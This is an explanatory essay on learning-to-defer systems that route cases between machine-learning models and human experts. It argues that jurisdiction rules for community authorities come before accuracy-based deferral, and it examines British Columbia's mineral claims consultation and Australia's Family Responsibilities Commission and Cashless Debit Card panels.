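*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) illustrates the problem with a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is unreliable on one unusual form of it. A threshold sends patients with that form to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising it, those patients would be better off with the model's uncertain answer. The model therefore has to learn about the doctor as well as the disease. A plain threshold is the special case in which the doctor is equally reliable on every patient.

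Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out a way to train the two parts of such a system together. A classifier makes decisions, and a "rejector" hands cases over. Training tries to minimise the total loss, meaning the cost of bad decisions:

system loss = classifier's loss on the cases it keeps + (expert's loss + cost of asking) on the cases it hands over

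If all errors count equally, the best rule is to defer a case x whenever

P(expert wrong | x) + c(x) < P(model wrong | x)

Here x is all the information the model receives about the case, P is a probability, and c(x) is the penalty for asking the expert, measured on the same scale as errors.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being wrong about a claim for housing support, and the burden of asking a panel is counted as equal to 5 percentage points of error. The case goes to a panel that gets 10% of such claims wrong, because 10 + 5 is less than 20, but not to one that gets 18% wrong, because 18 + 5 is more than 20. A rule that defers whenever the model's confidence is below 85% would send the claim to either panel, because its confidence here is 80%.

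Training the two parts together lets the classifier neglect cases that the expert handles well and concentrate on the rest. In 200 simulated trials, Mozannar and Sontag's method was 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average than training the parts separately and comparing their confidence. But the classifier may be poor at the cases it normally hands over, which matters if the expert doesn't answer.

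The rejector also needs a record of the expert's past decisions, marked right or wrong. A First Nation that controls its own data might reasonably refuse to supply one.

### What happens to an expert who scores badly

Madras and colleagues tested their method on the COMPAS data, predicting whether defendants would reoffend. The expert that the model could defer to was a second model with an extra fact about each defendant. In one test, they reversed the expert's decisions about younger defendants 30% of the time, and the deferring model learned to send it fewer of those cases.

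That is sensible engineering, but if the expert were a tribal court, a low score would reduce its caseload even though nobody had decided to take cases away. Madras and colleagues similarly suggest that if a doctor is biased against a group, a less biased model should probably defer fewer of that group's cases to the doctor.

Adding a fair expert may not make a system fairer. Mozannar and Sontag combined a hate-speech classifier with a simulated expert that was equally accurate on tweets in African-American English and other tweets. They measured discrimination as the gap between the two groups in the share of harmless tweets flagged. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for the expert, but 0.449 for a system that deferred to whichever was more confident. Their own method did not do significantly better. An agency can't assume that sending some cases to a fair panel will correct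 a biased model, because the result depends on which cases it sends.

### Choosing among several experts

When several deciders could take a case, the system adds each one's expected error to a penalty for consulting them, and sends the case to the one with the lowest total. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) develops training methods for this problem. An agency that buys a finished model is more likely to need the two-stage version, in which the predictors stay fixed and the system learns only where to send each case.

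*Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) describes a common problem in which a few experts can end up with most of the cases. A small community authority competing with a large, cheap office of agency staff could easily receive almost none. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) gives each decider its own long-run capacity limit. That could prevent overload, but the system would still treat the authority as one of several interchangeable reviewers.

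### Why accuracy cannot settle jurisdiction

Jurisdiction is the right to decide a certain class of cases. Learning to defer has no equivalent of this right.

For example, an agency might have 1,000 cases, 100 of which belong to a community authority under an agreement. The agency installs a deferral system and names the authority as the expert. The system defers 150 cases, but only 30 of them are among the authority's 100. The machine decides the authority's other 70 cases, and the authority receives 120 cases about people over whom it has no rights. The system is working as designed, because it defers a case when the authority's expected advantage outweighs the burden of asking, and that calculation doesn't include membership.

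A more accurate model can make this worse. If the system applies a penalty for consulting the panel equal to a 5-percentage-point increase in the chance of error, it decides every case where the model's chance of being wrong is below 5%, even if the panel is always right. As the model improves, more cases will fall below that threshold and the authority's caseload will shrink, possibly to zero, without anyone amending the agreement.

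Engineers could force the right result by setting the cost of asking far below zero for members' cases. But the system would still have to identify the members first, so this setting would be a jurisdiction rule written as a cost. Anyone who later adjusted the costs to save money could remove the authority's power without noticing.

Public law already separates expertise from the right to decide. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) notes that law sharply limits administrative agencies' power even where they are more expert than Congress and the courts. An agency does not gain the power to set taxes by having an excellent tax model.

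### Labels that record the agency's own judgement

The formula also depends on somebody knowing which past decisions were wrong. Researchers call the recorded answers "labels" and often treat them as the truth. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, distinguish the outcome people care about, such as a patient's medical need, from the proxy recorded in the data, such as the cost of the patient's care. In public services, the proxy is often the agency's own action. The child-welfare tool in Allegheny County predicts whether the county will place a child outside the home within two years, so its prediction is about the county's decisions as well as the child.

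Suppose a file holds 100 of an agency's past decisions about whether to remove a child. A panel of elders would have decided 15 of them differently, placing the child with a relative, and would have been right every time. If the agency's decisions are treated as the correct answers, the panel counts as wrong in 15 cases, while a model that reproduces the agency's decision in 90 cases counts as wrong in only 10. The deferral system will therefore tend to keep such cases with the model, and the more mistakes of this sort the agency made, the worse the panel will look.

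Follow-up data solves only part of this problem. If the county removed a child, nobody can observe what would have happened had she stayed. Guerdan and colleagues make this point about such decisions in general. Retraining can then spread the original error. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (2022) describes how bias can pass into both the classifier and the deferral rule when a system uses its own past outputs as the correct answers.

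One remedy is to use the authority's decisions as the labels, which would at least measure the model against the community's own standards. However, once the model could predict the panel's decisions well enough, the formula would stop referring cases to the panel. The panel would still have the right to decide those cases, just as a court does when its rulings are easy to predict.

### Jurisdiction first, learned deferral second

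The better design checks jurisdiction before it calculates a score. Cases that belong to the authority go to the authority, and uncertain ones wait for it to confirm membership. Learned deferral then divides the remaining cases between the machine and the agency's own staff. The table assumes that learned deferral picks out the same 120 of those cases as before.

| Design | Community authority | Agency staff | Machine |
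|---|---|---|---|
| Learned deferral alone | 150 cases, of which 30 are its own | None | 850, of which 70 are the authority's |
| Jurisdiction rule first | 100 cases, all its own | 120 | 780 |

Honouring the agreement means people now decide 220 cases instead of 150, and the agency should budget for the extra 70.

The jurisdiction rule should be written down, since a model doesn't need to learn what the parties have already agreed. Ordinary software can apply a written rule, and AI agents seem able to as well. *DelegationBench* (2026) tested when agents ask for permission before acting. The three models tested on explicit written rules scored between 97.3% and 100%, and all six errors were unnecessary questions, which are safer for a community authority than acting without permission. But the models were given the relevant facts, whereas an agency often doesn't know whether someone is a member.

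Putting jurisdiction first also gives the authority ordinary cases as well as unusual ones. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) found that common deferral methods defer a disproportionate share of cases from rare classes, where a class is a type of answer, such as a diagnosis, not a group of people. In a set of chest X-rays, the rare class made up 3.2% of the training images. When the three methods deferred 10% of all cases, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the rare ones.

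Pesenti and colleagues then asked 226 people to each classify 150 images of galaxies. Participants whose images came mostly from one class were less accurate on that class than participants with a more balanced set. The researchers suspect that long runs of the same answer made people doubt their judgement. Sorting galaxies is very different from hearing a family's case, so this is weak evidence about elders. But it suggests that a panel's accuracy depends partly on the mix of cases it receives, which most deferral methods ignore.

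Learned deferral can still be useful within the authority's own jurisdiction. A housing committee might choose the labels and penalties used to train the software, then let it approve routine renewals and refer only doubtful ones to the committee. As long as the committee can withdraw this permission, it is delegating its own power, much as a court does when it lets a registrar handle uncontested paperwork.

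### When the queue gets long

People take time to decide, and recent research tries to account for this in the deferral rule. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, studied deferral on social media, where Facebook alone had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month. In their model, the software keeps or removes each post on arrival and separately determines whether to send it for review. It sends a post only if the likely benefit of review outweighs the delay it would add.

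Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, apply a similar idea to language models that answer questions. Their system defers when the model's chance of being right is below

1 − M / cₑ

where cₑ is the cost of a wrong answer and M is the full cost of one more referral, including the extra waiting it causes for later cases. Suppose a wrong answer costs 10. With a short queue, M might be 2, so the system refers any answer with less than an 80% chance of being right. With a long queue, M might be 5, and the threshold falls to 50%. An answer with a 70% chance of being right would go to the expert on a quiet day and straight to the user on a busy one. When the queue is full, the system stops referring anything.

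Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right, but the machine still answers when the experts' queue is full. This rule is reasonable for a moderation team or a help desk, where the organisation wants the best overall result from limited staff. It would be a bad rule for a community authority, because an agency could take over the authority's cases by sending too many or funding too few hearings.

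### A waiting period in an automated registry

Since March 2025, mineral claims in British Columbia have had to wait for registration while provincial staff consult First Nations. The system uses fixed rules, and First Nations have a right to be consulted but not to make a binding decision. Before then, prospectors selected land on an online map, paid a fee and received a claim automatically. The Government of British Columbia's *Mineral Claims Consultation Framework* (2025), a pamphlet for First Nations, acknowledges that the province consulted nobody before registering a claim under the old system. In 2023, the province's Supreme Court ruled that this process did not allow the province to meet its constitutional duty to consult.

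Before the change, a prospector got the claim at once and a First Nation had to object afterwards, whereas now the prospector waits while the land stays unclaimed. The target is 90 to 120 days, but the average was 127 in January 2026, according to the industry association quoted in Canadian Mining Journal's *British Columbia lifts budget to support mineral claims permitting* (2026). By April, the association put the overrun at a little more than three weeks, and miners feared missing the summer exploration season.

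The target time for processing mineral claims in B.C. includes only 30 days for consulting First Nations, according to Global News' *B.C. mineral claims processing time still falling short, industry says*. Even if everything ran on time, at least two-thirds of the wait would be for other steps. An agency that reports on delays in community decisions should measure its own part of the process separately, or the community will get the blame for the agency's backlog.

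First Nations leaders had a different complaint. The Northern Miner's *First Nations slam BC mining claims framework* reports that Terry Teegee, regional chief of the British Columbia Assembly of First Nations, called the framework a step backward because he reads the province's Indigenous rights law as requiring consent. The province's appeal court ruled in December 2025 that this law should be incorporated into provincial laws, and the government has appealed to the Supreme Court of Canada.

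### Deadlines and emergencies

A deadline has to fit the way the authority works. If a village assembly meets every 28 days and notices arrive at random, a 14-day deadline will expire before the next meeting in half of all cases. The clock should start when the authority has the complete file, and pause while the agency supplies anything it left out. The agency also needs a deadline for carrying out the decision, because a tenant who wins could still be evicted before anyone updates the database.

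Some cases are too urgent to wait for any reasonable deadline. In child protection, the usual answer is a temporary measure that leaves the main decision open. The US Indian Child Welfare Act lets a state remove a child in an emergency to prevent imminent physical harm, but the removal must end as soon as it is no longer necessary. Under the Bureau of Indian Affairs' 2016 rule, the emergency proceeding should last no more than 30 days unless the court finds that returning the child would be dangerous, that it could not transfer the case to the tribe, and that an ordinary proceeding could not be started.

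The time limit matters because a temporary measure can influence the final decision. A child who has spent a year with foster parents has a school and friends there, and the agency can argue that moving her would harm her. An agreement could bar the agency from using time spent under a temporary measure as evidence against the authority's preferred placement. But that rule would sometimes be hard on the child, so a short limit is the better protection.

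In benefits cases, the emergency is usually that someone has no money, and the temporary measure is to pay them. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their benefits. A routing agreement could apply the same principle by continuing existing payments until the authority decides. A new applicant has no payment to continue, so the agreement would have to provide for an interim one.

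### If the authority does not reply

Every deadline needs a default, the outcome that takes effect if the authority misses the deadline. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the agency sent 720 notices in time and the authority left 30% of them unanswered. A default would settle those 216 cases, so it deserves as much negotiation as the main rule.

| Default on no reply | Who bears the burden | Agency's incentive |
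|---|---|---|
| The agency's proposal takes effect | The person affected, and the authority, which loses the case | Send notices late or without enough detail |
| The machine's output takes effect | The same, without any human decision | The same, with a saving in staff time |
| An existing benefit or placement continues | The agency, or anyone at risk from the existing arrangement | Help the authority reply |
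| The agency grants a new request | Public funds, and the applicant if the agency later reclaims the money | Help the authority reply |
| The agency refuses a new request | The applicant | Little reason to chase a reply |
| The case waits indefinitely | The applicant, or the agency if it wants to end something | Depends on who gains from delay |
| Another community body decides | That body, which takes on extra work | Little to gain from delay |
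| An independent person decides | The authority, which loses the case, though not to the agency | Little to gain from delay |

Using the machine's output is probably the worst of these options. It removes the human decision and relies on a model whose training may have given little weight to the cases it was meant to hand over.

No single default suits every decision. Continuing the existing arrangement while a case waits protects a tenant who might lose a subsidy, but it gives nothing to a family applying for one and could leave a child in a dangerous home. A sensible agreement might continue existing benefits, pay urgent new claims provisionally, and send child-protection cases to a second community body after a short protective measure.

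Agencies can fairly object that if silence always favours the member, an authority could approve a doubtful claim by not answering, and nobody would have to defend the decision. Sending unanswered cases to a second community body deals with this better than letting the agency win by default. The second body would need its own funding and at least some people who don't sit on the first.

British Columbia escalates overdue applications for exploration permits (which are separate from mineral claims) within government. Files that miss the new service standard go to the chief permitting officer for a decision within 14 days, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *AME Roundup Video*. This may well speed up permits, but an agreement on community decisions that copied the rule would return every late case to the state, including cases the state had delayed.

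### How a panel falls behind

A queue can grow quickly even if everyone does their job. Take a panel that hears 20 cases a week and receives 25. After 26 weeks, 130 cases are waiting:

(25 − 20) × 26 = 130

If the panel takes cases in order, a case that arrives at that point waits 130 / 20 = 6.5 weeks. One that arrives after a year waits 13 weeks.

If cases also have a four-week deadline, the queue reaches its limit in week 16, when it holds 80 cases, or four weeks' work. Cases that arrive later can't all be heard in time, and the first of them expire in week 20. From then on, the panel still hears 20 cases a week, but about five a week go to the default. If the default favours the agency, the authority loses jurisdiction over a fifth of its cases.

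The table starts from the 130 waiting cases, without a deadline, and compares some remedies.

| Remedy | New cases a week | Hearings a week | Time to clear the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 20 | Never, and it grows by 5 a week |
| Fund more hearings | 25 | 30 | 26 weeks |
| Narrow the trigger | 18 | 20 | 65 weeks |
| Hear urgent cases first | 25 | 20 | Never, and it grows by 5 a week |

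Funding is the only one of these that clears the queue without taking cases from the authority. Paying for exactly 25 hearings a week would not be enough, because the 130 cases would remain and any busy week would add to them. Even a panel that starts with no backlog needs some spare capacity. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with random arrivals and hearing times, the average number of unfinished cases is

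arrivals / (hearings − arrivals)

When 25 cases arrive each week, a panel that can hear 26 a week has an average of 25 unfinished cases, while a panel that can hear 30 has an average of five. An agency that tries to save money by keeping the panel fully booked will cause long waits.

British Columbia responded to its own delays in January 2026 with C$2 million more for the mineral claims framework. Extra money shortens delays only if it is spent on the slow step. If a First Nation's office has one person reading notices, hiring more ministry staff to send them faster will only lengthen her queue. A community may also have only a few elders whom families would accept as judges, and higher pay would not increase their number.

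Narrowing the trigger reduces new cases, by seven a week in this example, but it also gives up part of the authority's jurisdiction, so the authority should choose which cases to give up. It might, for instance, leave uncontested renewals to the agency and keep all terminations. If the agency can narrow the trigger on its own whenever the queue gets long, the result is much like the full queue in Saketos and colleagues' system. British Columbia has gone further in its northwestern and north-central regions, where it has stopped registering new mineral claims until the end of January 2027 during land-use planning with First Nations, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. extends pause on new mineral claims in northern regions to 2027* (2026). Such a pause works for mining claims, but it would be cruel to people who need rent subsidies.

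Hearing urgent cases first changes which cases wait, but not how many. Suppose eight of the 25 weekly cases are urgent and the panel hears those immediately. That leaves 12 places a week for the other 17, so the 130 cases waiting after 26 weeks are all non-urgent, and a new non-urgent case waits almost 11 weeks instead of 6.5. Putting urgent cases first is usually worth the longer wait, because an eviction next week matters more than a disputed overpayment from last year. Reserving a few hearings for the oldest cases keeps them from waiting forever. Lykouris and Weng's software would review whichever type of post had the longest queue, adjusted for difficulty. That rule is a poor guide when a short queue might consist entirely of evictions.

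The panel can also look for cases that raise the same question. If 40 of the 130 depend on whether a grandmother's pension counts as household income, one ruling could settle that point in all of them, provided the agency has agreed to apply the panel's rulings to similar cases.

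## Community panels in Australian welfare administration

Australia has tried two ways of giving local people formal power over their neighbours' welfare payments. In Queensland, panels of the Family Responsibilities Commission hear cases from five Indigenous communities and can order the federal government to restrict how a person spends part of a payment. The federal Cashless Debit Card instead restricted payments for thousands of people automatically, and in two regions a local panel could then change the restricted share for someone who applied.

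Both schemes ran on fixed rules and neither used AI. No model estimated who was likely to drink the rent money.

### From a missed afternoon to a notice

The Australian and Queensland governments set up the Commission in 2008 with the Cape York Institute, a policy organisation founded by the Aboriginal lawyer Noel Pearson. It works in Aurukun, Coen, Doomadgee, Hope Vale and Mossman Gorge, according to the Education, Arts and Communities Committee's *Report on visit to Hope Vale and Cooktown* (2025).

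A case starts when another public body sends a notice. Under Queensland's *Family Responsibilities Commission Act 2008*, as it stood in October 2022, five kinds of event triggered a notice.

| Event | Who sends the notice | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A pupil misses all or part of three school days in a term without a reasonable explanation | School principal | 10 school days after the third absence |
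| A child of compulsory school age is not enrolled | Head of the education department | As soon as practicable |
| Someone alleges harm, or a risk of harm, to a child | Head of the child-protection department | 5 business days after any investigation ends, or after learning of the allegation |
| A court convicts a person or makes a domestic-violence protection order | Court officer | 10 business days |
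| A social-housing tenant breaches the tenancy, for example by ignoring a notice about rent a week overdue | Landlord | 5 business days |

Three missed afternoons are enough to meet the school-absence trigger, and ordinary software could count them. But the principal has to judge whether the family's explanation is reasonable, so even this simple trigger includes a human decision. The child-protection trigger requires only an allegation. In August 2024, Queensland changed the rules on court notices about young offenders.

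This kind of notice is easier to dispute than a risk score. For example, a mother who receives one knows which three days the school means and can explain that the family was at a funeral.

After receiving a notice, the commissioner, who heads the Commission, decides whether the person falls under its authority and whether the matter warrants a hearing, which the Commission calls a "conference". She may consider earlier notices and how much school the child has missed. The Commission normally has a year from the notice to hold the conference, which is a long time given the Act's aim of intervening early.

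### Who counts as a community member

To be a community member under the Act, a person or their partner must receive one of the listed federal welfare payments. The person must also usually live in one of the communities, have usually lived there when the test took effect, or have lived there for at least three months at any time since. Someone who lived in Hope Vale for three months in 2012 and has lived in Cairns since would still be a community member in 2026 if she received a listed payment. Queensland Parliament has kept this test in the version of the Act in force since 1 April 2026.

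The long look-back period covers community members who have moved to a city, but also people whose connection with the place was brief. In doubtful cases, the Commission can look at addresses, tenancies, school enrolments and time spent away. For Aboriginal people and Torres Strait Islanders, it can consider how family and kinship ties affect where a person usually lives.

Neither part of the test depends on whether a person is Indigenous or belongs to a particular people. A non-Indigenous resident on benefits comes under the Commission, while an Aboriginal father with a job normally doesn't, even if his children often miss school. The commissioner, Tammy Williams, told the Queensland Parliament's Education, Arts and Communities Committee that she has no jurisdiction over children in working families or over offenders with jobs (*Public Hearing—Oversight of the Family Responsibilities Commission*,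 2025).

Defining membership by receipt of welfare makes sense if the aim is to attach conditions to welfare, because the payment is what the Commission can restrict. It makes much less sense as a definition of a community, because a people deciding who belonged to it would be unlikely to exclude members when they found work.

The order of the checks protects welfare recipients' privacy, because schools and landlords can send notices without having to learn who is on benefits. But it reduces the privacy of other families, because the Commission holds allegations about people over whom it has no authority until the commissioner finds that a notice doesn't concern a community member and must destroy it. The rule also misses some people, because the bodies that send notices don't have to investigate whether someone once lived in one of the communities.

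### Who sits on the panel

The usual panel consists of the commissioner, who must be a lawyer of at least five years' standing, and two local commissioners from the community concerned. Since 2010, the commissioner has also been able to give a case to three local commissioners, one of whom chairs the panel. A coordinator in the community nominates them for each case after consulting the local commissioners there, and the commissioner appoints them. The coordinator and the commissioner must both consider whether the nominees are appropriate for the person's clan or family group, and whether the matter calls for men or women.

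Panels must try to agree, and decide by majority if they can't. On the usual panel, the two local commissioners can outvote the commissioner, but if they disagree, she has the deciding vote. The record must include any dissenting member's decision and reasons.

Williams told the Education, Arts and Communities Committee that local commissioners are decision-makers rather than advisers, and the voting rule supports her claim. She contrasted the commissioners with the elders in Queensland's Murri Court, who advise the magistrate on sentencing Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander offenders but do not decide the sentence.

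The community has less control over who becomes a local commissioner. The minister must ask the local community justice group for nominations. If practicable, the minister should choose only from the group's nominees and make sure that the area's clans or families have representatives. But the minister can nominate other people if the group puts forward too few eligible candidates. The Governor in Council, in effect the state cabinet, formally appoints local commissioners. It can remove them for incapacity, carelessness, incompetence, inefficiency or disregard of the Act's principles, but the group that nominated them cannot. Ministers cannot tell a local commissioner how to decide a case.

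The Act also bars some people who might understand the process best from becoming local commissioners. Anyone who has signed an agreement with the Commission after a conference, or received an order or even a reprimand from it, is ineligible. The bar has no time limit, so a mother who signed such an agreement in 2009 would still be ineligible even if her children had never missed school since.

Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in places this small. Hope Vale, for example, has about 1,500 residents. A member with a conflicting interest must disclose it to the other two members, and can take part only if they agree. A stricter rule excluding every relative might make it impossible to form a panel, but under the current one, members must decide whether a colleague they work with regularly can be fair. Parliament evidently expected that judging neighbours could be unpleasant, because the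 Act makes it an offence to retaliate against commissioners or their families, and to punish someone because of a notice.

### What the panel can order

Conferences are private, and people speak for themselves. They can bring a supporter, but they need the panel's permission to bring a lawyer. Courts and tribunals cannot use what people say there as evidence, except in an appeal against the Commission's decision. If someone misses the first conference, the Commission reschedules it. If they also miss the second, the panel can decide without them, provided it has enough information and took reasonable steps to notify them.

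The panel can sign an agreement with the person, who may promise to attend a support service, such as counselling, or accept income management. Under income management, the government pays part of the person's benefit in a form that can't be spent on certain things, such as alcohol. These agreements are not entirely voluntary, because the person knows that the panel can order much the same thing.

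Without an agreement, the panel has five options:

- take no further action
- reprimand the person
- recommend a support service
- direct the person to attend a service for up to a year
- order income management for between three months and a year.

Before choosing income management, the panel must consider whether directing the person to attend a service would be more appropriate. If the person fails to attend a required service, the Commission can impose income management, lengthen an existing period of it, or raise the restricted share. It must first give at least 14 days' notice and hear the person's reasons.

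An income-management order sets its duration and the share of the payment it covers, and the Commission sends it to the head of the federal welfare department. Williams told the committee that the order binds that official and no other body in the country has this power. In the terms used for the Universal Credit model, local commissioners can decide individual cases, and the agency must comply.

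### The commissioner's endorsement

When three local commissioners sit without the commissioner, they can issue a reprimand or direct someone to a service on their own authority. If they propose income management, they must adjourn and ask her to endorse it. If she refuses, she joins the panel as a fourth member, and the four of them decide whether to affirm the proposal.

If all three local commissioners want income management, they can outvote the commissioner three to one when she joins the panel. If only two want it and she votes against, the panel splits two to two and the proposal fails for lack of a majority. On the usual panel, the same two would have outvoted her two to one. An all-local panel therefore has less power than the usual one when its members disagree.

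There is a case for the extra check because income management is the most severe order available and the commissioner must monitor all-local panels for consistency with other decisions. She can also delegate the endorsement to the panel's chair, if the chair is suitably qualified, which would leave the decision entirely to local people.

### Challenging a decision

A person can appeal to a Magistrates Court within 28 days of receiving notice of the decision and of the right to appeal, but only on a question of law. A mother who says the panel misunderstood why her son was absent usually can't appeal on that ground alone. If she finds a legal error, the court can replace the decision. But it can't suspend the order while it considers the case, so a three-month order could expire before she wins.

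She can also ask the Commission itself to change or end the order. If it doesn't decide within two months, the law treats her request as refused. This lets her appeal, but it also makes her bear the consequences of a delay she has little control over.

### How often panels use income management

The registrar, Helen Weedon, told the committee that in the year to June 2024, 54 people were on income management that the Commission had imposed or agreed at a conference. She put this at 10.6% of finalised conference outcomes, so panels appear to treat it as a last resort. In the same year, the Commission signed a record 176 voluntary plans with people who had asked for help, up 238% on the year before, having signed none before 2020. It did this work with 36 local commissioners and fewer than 25 full-time-equivalent staff.

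People can also volunteer for income management. Between March 2021 and June 2024, 55% of volunteers had previously been on it through a conference. Weedon took this as a sign that compulsory income management leads people to choose it later. That may be true for many of them, since some clients reported that it helped them budget or protected them from relatives who took their money. But others may have volunteered to avoid another order, and the percentage doesn't distinguish between the two groups. People can't always leave by choice either, since the commissioner can refuse to end an arrangement if she thinks doing so would harm children or other vulnerable people in the community.

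The growth was partly due to a better card. Until about 2020, people on income management used the BasicsCard, which worked only in shops that had signed up to accept it. Williams said that demand rose once people had the Cashless Debit Card, which they could use online and while travelling.

None of these figures shows whether more children went to school. The federal government's 2012 evaluation of the Cape York reforms reported large gains in attendance at Aurukun, but the Commission was introduced alongside attendance case managers and a new model of schooling, so its own effect is hard to separate. Agencies mostly publish newer attendance data for whole communities or regions, which include the working families outside the Commission's jurisdiction. A rise in Coen's overall attendance could therefore come entirely from children whose parents never received a notice.

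The Commission also has trouble getting information about its own clients. Public bodies must generally comply with the commissioner's requests for relevant information, but Williams told the committee that some agencies and community organisations refuse because they don't understand her powers. Information from the prison service arrives late or in a form she can't use properly. An agency that doesn't supply usable information on time can weaken a panel's decisions even if it obeys every order the panel makes.

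### The Cashless Debit Card and its panels

The federal government introduced the Cashless Debit Card in 2016 in Ceduna, South Australia, and the East Kimberley, Western Australia, and later extended it to other regions. For most participants, 80% of each welfare payment went onto the card, which couldn't be used to buy alcohol, gamble or withdraw cash. The other 20% went into an ordinary account.

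Outside Cape York, no panel decided who got the card. In most regions, people were generally placed on it if they lived there and received a listed payment, but before August 2022 people in the Northern Territory who were on income management could choose whether to switch to it. In Cape York, participants were placed on it through the Commission. The Department of Social Services (2022) counted 98 participants in Cape York on 2 September 2022, compared with 1,065 in Ceduna and 1,938 in the East Kimberley. Its figures for all regions add up to 17,193.

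Ceduna had one community panel and the East Kimberley had two, in Kununurra and Wyndham. A participant could ask the panel to reduce the restricted share of their payment from 80% to as little as 50%. On a fortnightly payment of A$600, a reduction to 50% would raise the unrestricted part from A$120 to A$300. The Goldfields region in Western Australia and the Bundaberg and Hervey Bay region in Queensland had no panels, although more than half of all participants lived in these two regions.

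People kept full control of their money unless the Commission's panels acted, whereas the Cashless Debit Card's 80% restriction stayed in place unless the panels in Ceduna and the East Kimberley eased it. A local commissioner who opposed income management could vote against every order, but a panel member in Ceduna who opposed the card could only ease the restriction for people who applied.

By 2 September 2022, the Ceduna panel had approved 148 of 191 applications (77%), while the East Kimberley panels had approved 15 of 52 (29%). Participants could also leave the card completely in two ways, both through the department.

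| Route | Test | Effect of approval | Ceduna: approved / applications | East Kimberley: approved / applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community panel | Not published with the counts | A different restricted share | 148 / 191 | 15 / 52 |
| Departmental exit | Reasonable and responsible management of one's affairs, including money | Leaving the card | 44 / 406 | 40 / 562 |
| Departmental wellbeing exemption | Serious risk from the card to mental, physical or emotional wellbeing | Leaving the card | 36 / 49 | 37 / 56 |

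### What the counts cannot show

The Ceduna column shows that the panel approved 77% of applications for more cash, while the department approved 11% of requests to leave the scheme. This difference doesn't prove that neighbours are kinder than officials, because the two bodies applied different tests and their approval rates could differ widely even if both applied them perfectly.

The exit figures also include many applications that nobody decided on their merits. In Ceduna, 262 of the 406 applications were recorded as withdrawn, a category that includes people who had become ineligible by the time of the decision. Of the 120 applications that the department either approved or refused, it approved 44, or 37%. The panel figures have no category for withdrawals, and the panel's approvals and refusals add up to its total applications. The department notes that people sometimes withdrew from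 the panel process too, so it is unclear how those withdrawals were counted.

In the East Kimberley, by contrast, the panels approved 29% of applications, while the department granted 66% of requests for wellbeing exemptions. This doesn't show that officials were more lenient either, because people who applied for an exemption on health grounds may have had unusually strong cases.

The gap between the panels in the two regions is just as hard to interpret. The East Kimberley panels may have been stricter, or their applicants may have had weaker cases. Perhaps someone in Ceduna helped people prepare applications and discouraged applications that had no chance. Any of these could produce the same counts. Judging the panels' fairness would require the reasons for each decision and some record of each applicant's circumstances.

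The department published the share of Ceduna applicants who were Indigenous, which allows a rough check for unequal treatment. Indigenous people made up 56% of the approvals and 67% of the refusals. This means that about 74% of applications from Indigenous people were approved (83 of 112), compared with about 82% of those from everyone else (65 of 79). With so few cases, this difference could easily be due to chance.

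The difference in who applied was larger. Indigenous people made up about 59% of the panel's applicants but 76% of Ceduna's participants in September 2022. The comparison is imperfect because the applications had built up over time and some people may have applied more than once, but it suggests that the panel may have been reaching Indigenous participants less well than others.

The counts don't show why people didn't apply. Some may not have known about the panel, and others may have been content with the card. Still others may have avoided the panel because asking for more cash could mean discussing their drinking or debts with people they see at the shop. An approval rate covers only people who applied, so it doesn't reflect any of these reasons.

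### Authority restored or borrowed

Supporters of the Commission believe that welfare without obligations weakened families and elders in Cape York, and that local panels give them back some authority. The Queensland Government's *Welfare reform* describes the Commission's purpose as restoring local authority through these conferences. A parent whose child is missing school talks to people who know the family and can refer her to help nearby. This plausibly works better than a letter from Canberra, at least for some families. Williams argues that the long-term aim is for people to manage without the Commission.

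Critics argue that panel members enforce rules somebody else wrote, under a compulsory scheme their communities didn't choose, and take the blame from their neighbours when it hurts people. The Act fixes the triggers and the penalties. The minister recommends which communities come under it and must consider the Act's objects, but the Act doesn't require the community's consent. A three-member board advises on how the Commission operates, with one member each from the state minister, the federal government and the Cape York Institute, and no reserved seat for any of the five communities.

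Doomadgee complicates the criticism, because the community there refused part of the scheme and got its way. According to the Education, Arts and Communities Committee, the community did not support the trigger for domestic and family violence, and the Commission doesn't use that trigger there. But this outcome seems to have depended on governments choosing to respect the refusal, as the 2022 text of the Act gives communities no such veto.

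The criticism applies more strongly to the Cashless Debit Card. Some Aboriginal leaders in each of the first two regions had asked for action on alcohol and backed the card. One of them, Lawford Benning of Kununurra, withdrew his support in 2017 and said he felt used. In any case, a few leaders' support doesn't amount to the consent of everyone who lost control of 80% of their income.

Opponents of the card who were invited to join a panel faced a dilemma. They could serve and get a neighbour another A$180 in cash each fortnight, but doing so also helped the government present the card as community-run. Refusing kept them at a distance from the scheme but left the decisions to people who might be stricter. The 163 approvals in the department's figures helped the people who received them, but opponents could still object that the restriction needed a better justification in the first place.

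On balance, the Commission is the better example of community authority, because its local members can decide that there should be no restriction. It is still a state body, and the state appoints its members. Its authority comes from an Act of Parliament and does not depend on recognising the Aboriginal law of Hope Vale or Aurukun, although panels must take Aboriginal tradition and Island custom into account.

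### The end of the card and the survival of the Commission

Evaluations of the card focused on whether it reduced drinking, gambling and drug use. The Australian National Audit Office concluded in 2018 that weak monitoring and evaluation made it hard to tell whether the card had reduced social harm. University of Adelaide researchers later found signs that people were drinking less, but could not attribute the change to the card alone. In 2022, the Audit Office reported that the government still had not shown the card was meeting its objectives.

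These studies were not designed to measure the panels' effect, so they do not establish whether the Ceduna panel improved many lives or made very little difference. To measure that effect, researchers would have had to compare outcomes for people whose restricted share fell with outcomes for similar people whose share stayed at 80%.

A new federal government legislated in 2022 to end the card. Participants in the four regions outside Cape York and the Northern Territory could leave it from October that year, and it ended in March 2023. The panels could vary the restricted share of a person's payment, but they never had a say in whether the card continued. Some residents had wanted it gone for years and others wanted to keep it, but the federal government made the decision.

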